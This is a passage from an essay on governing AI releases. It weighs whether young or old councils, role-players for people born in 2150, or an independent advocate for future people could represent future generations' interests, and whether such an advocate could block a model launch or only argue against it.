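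A council of twenty-year-olds would probably have less reason to hurry than a council of seventy-year-olds, and its members would live to see more of the consequences. They might still die during a long delay, however. Someone playing a woman born in 2150 doesn't face that risk in that role, but has to guess what the woman will value, and AI may change that more than anything else.

An independent advocate might protect future people's interests better if that were her only job. American research rules require a similar advocate for some children in state care. She could insist on seeing the evidence about unreleased models and object when a company or government counted its own gain as a benefit to future people. But consulting a child's advocate doesn't by itself entitle a hospital to operate, and living people would have to decide whether the advocate for future people could stop a launch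 or only argue against it.
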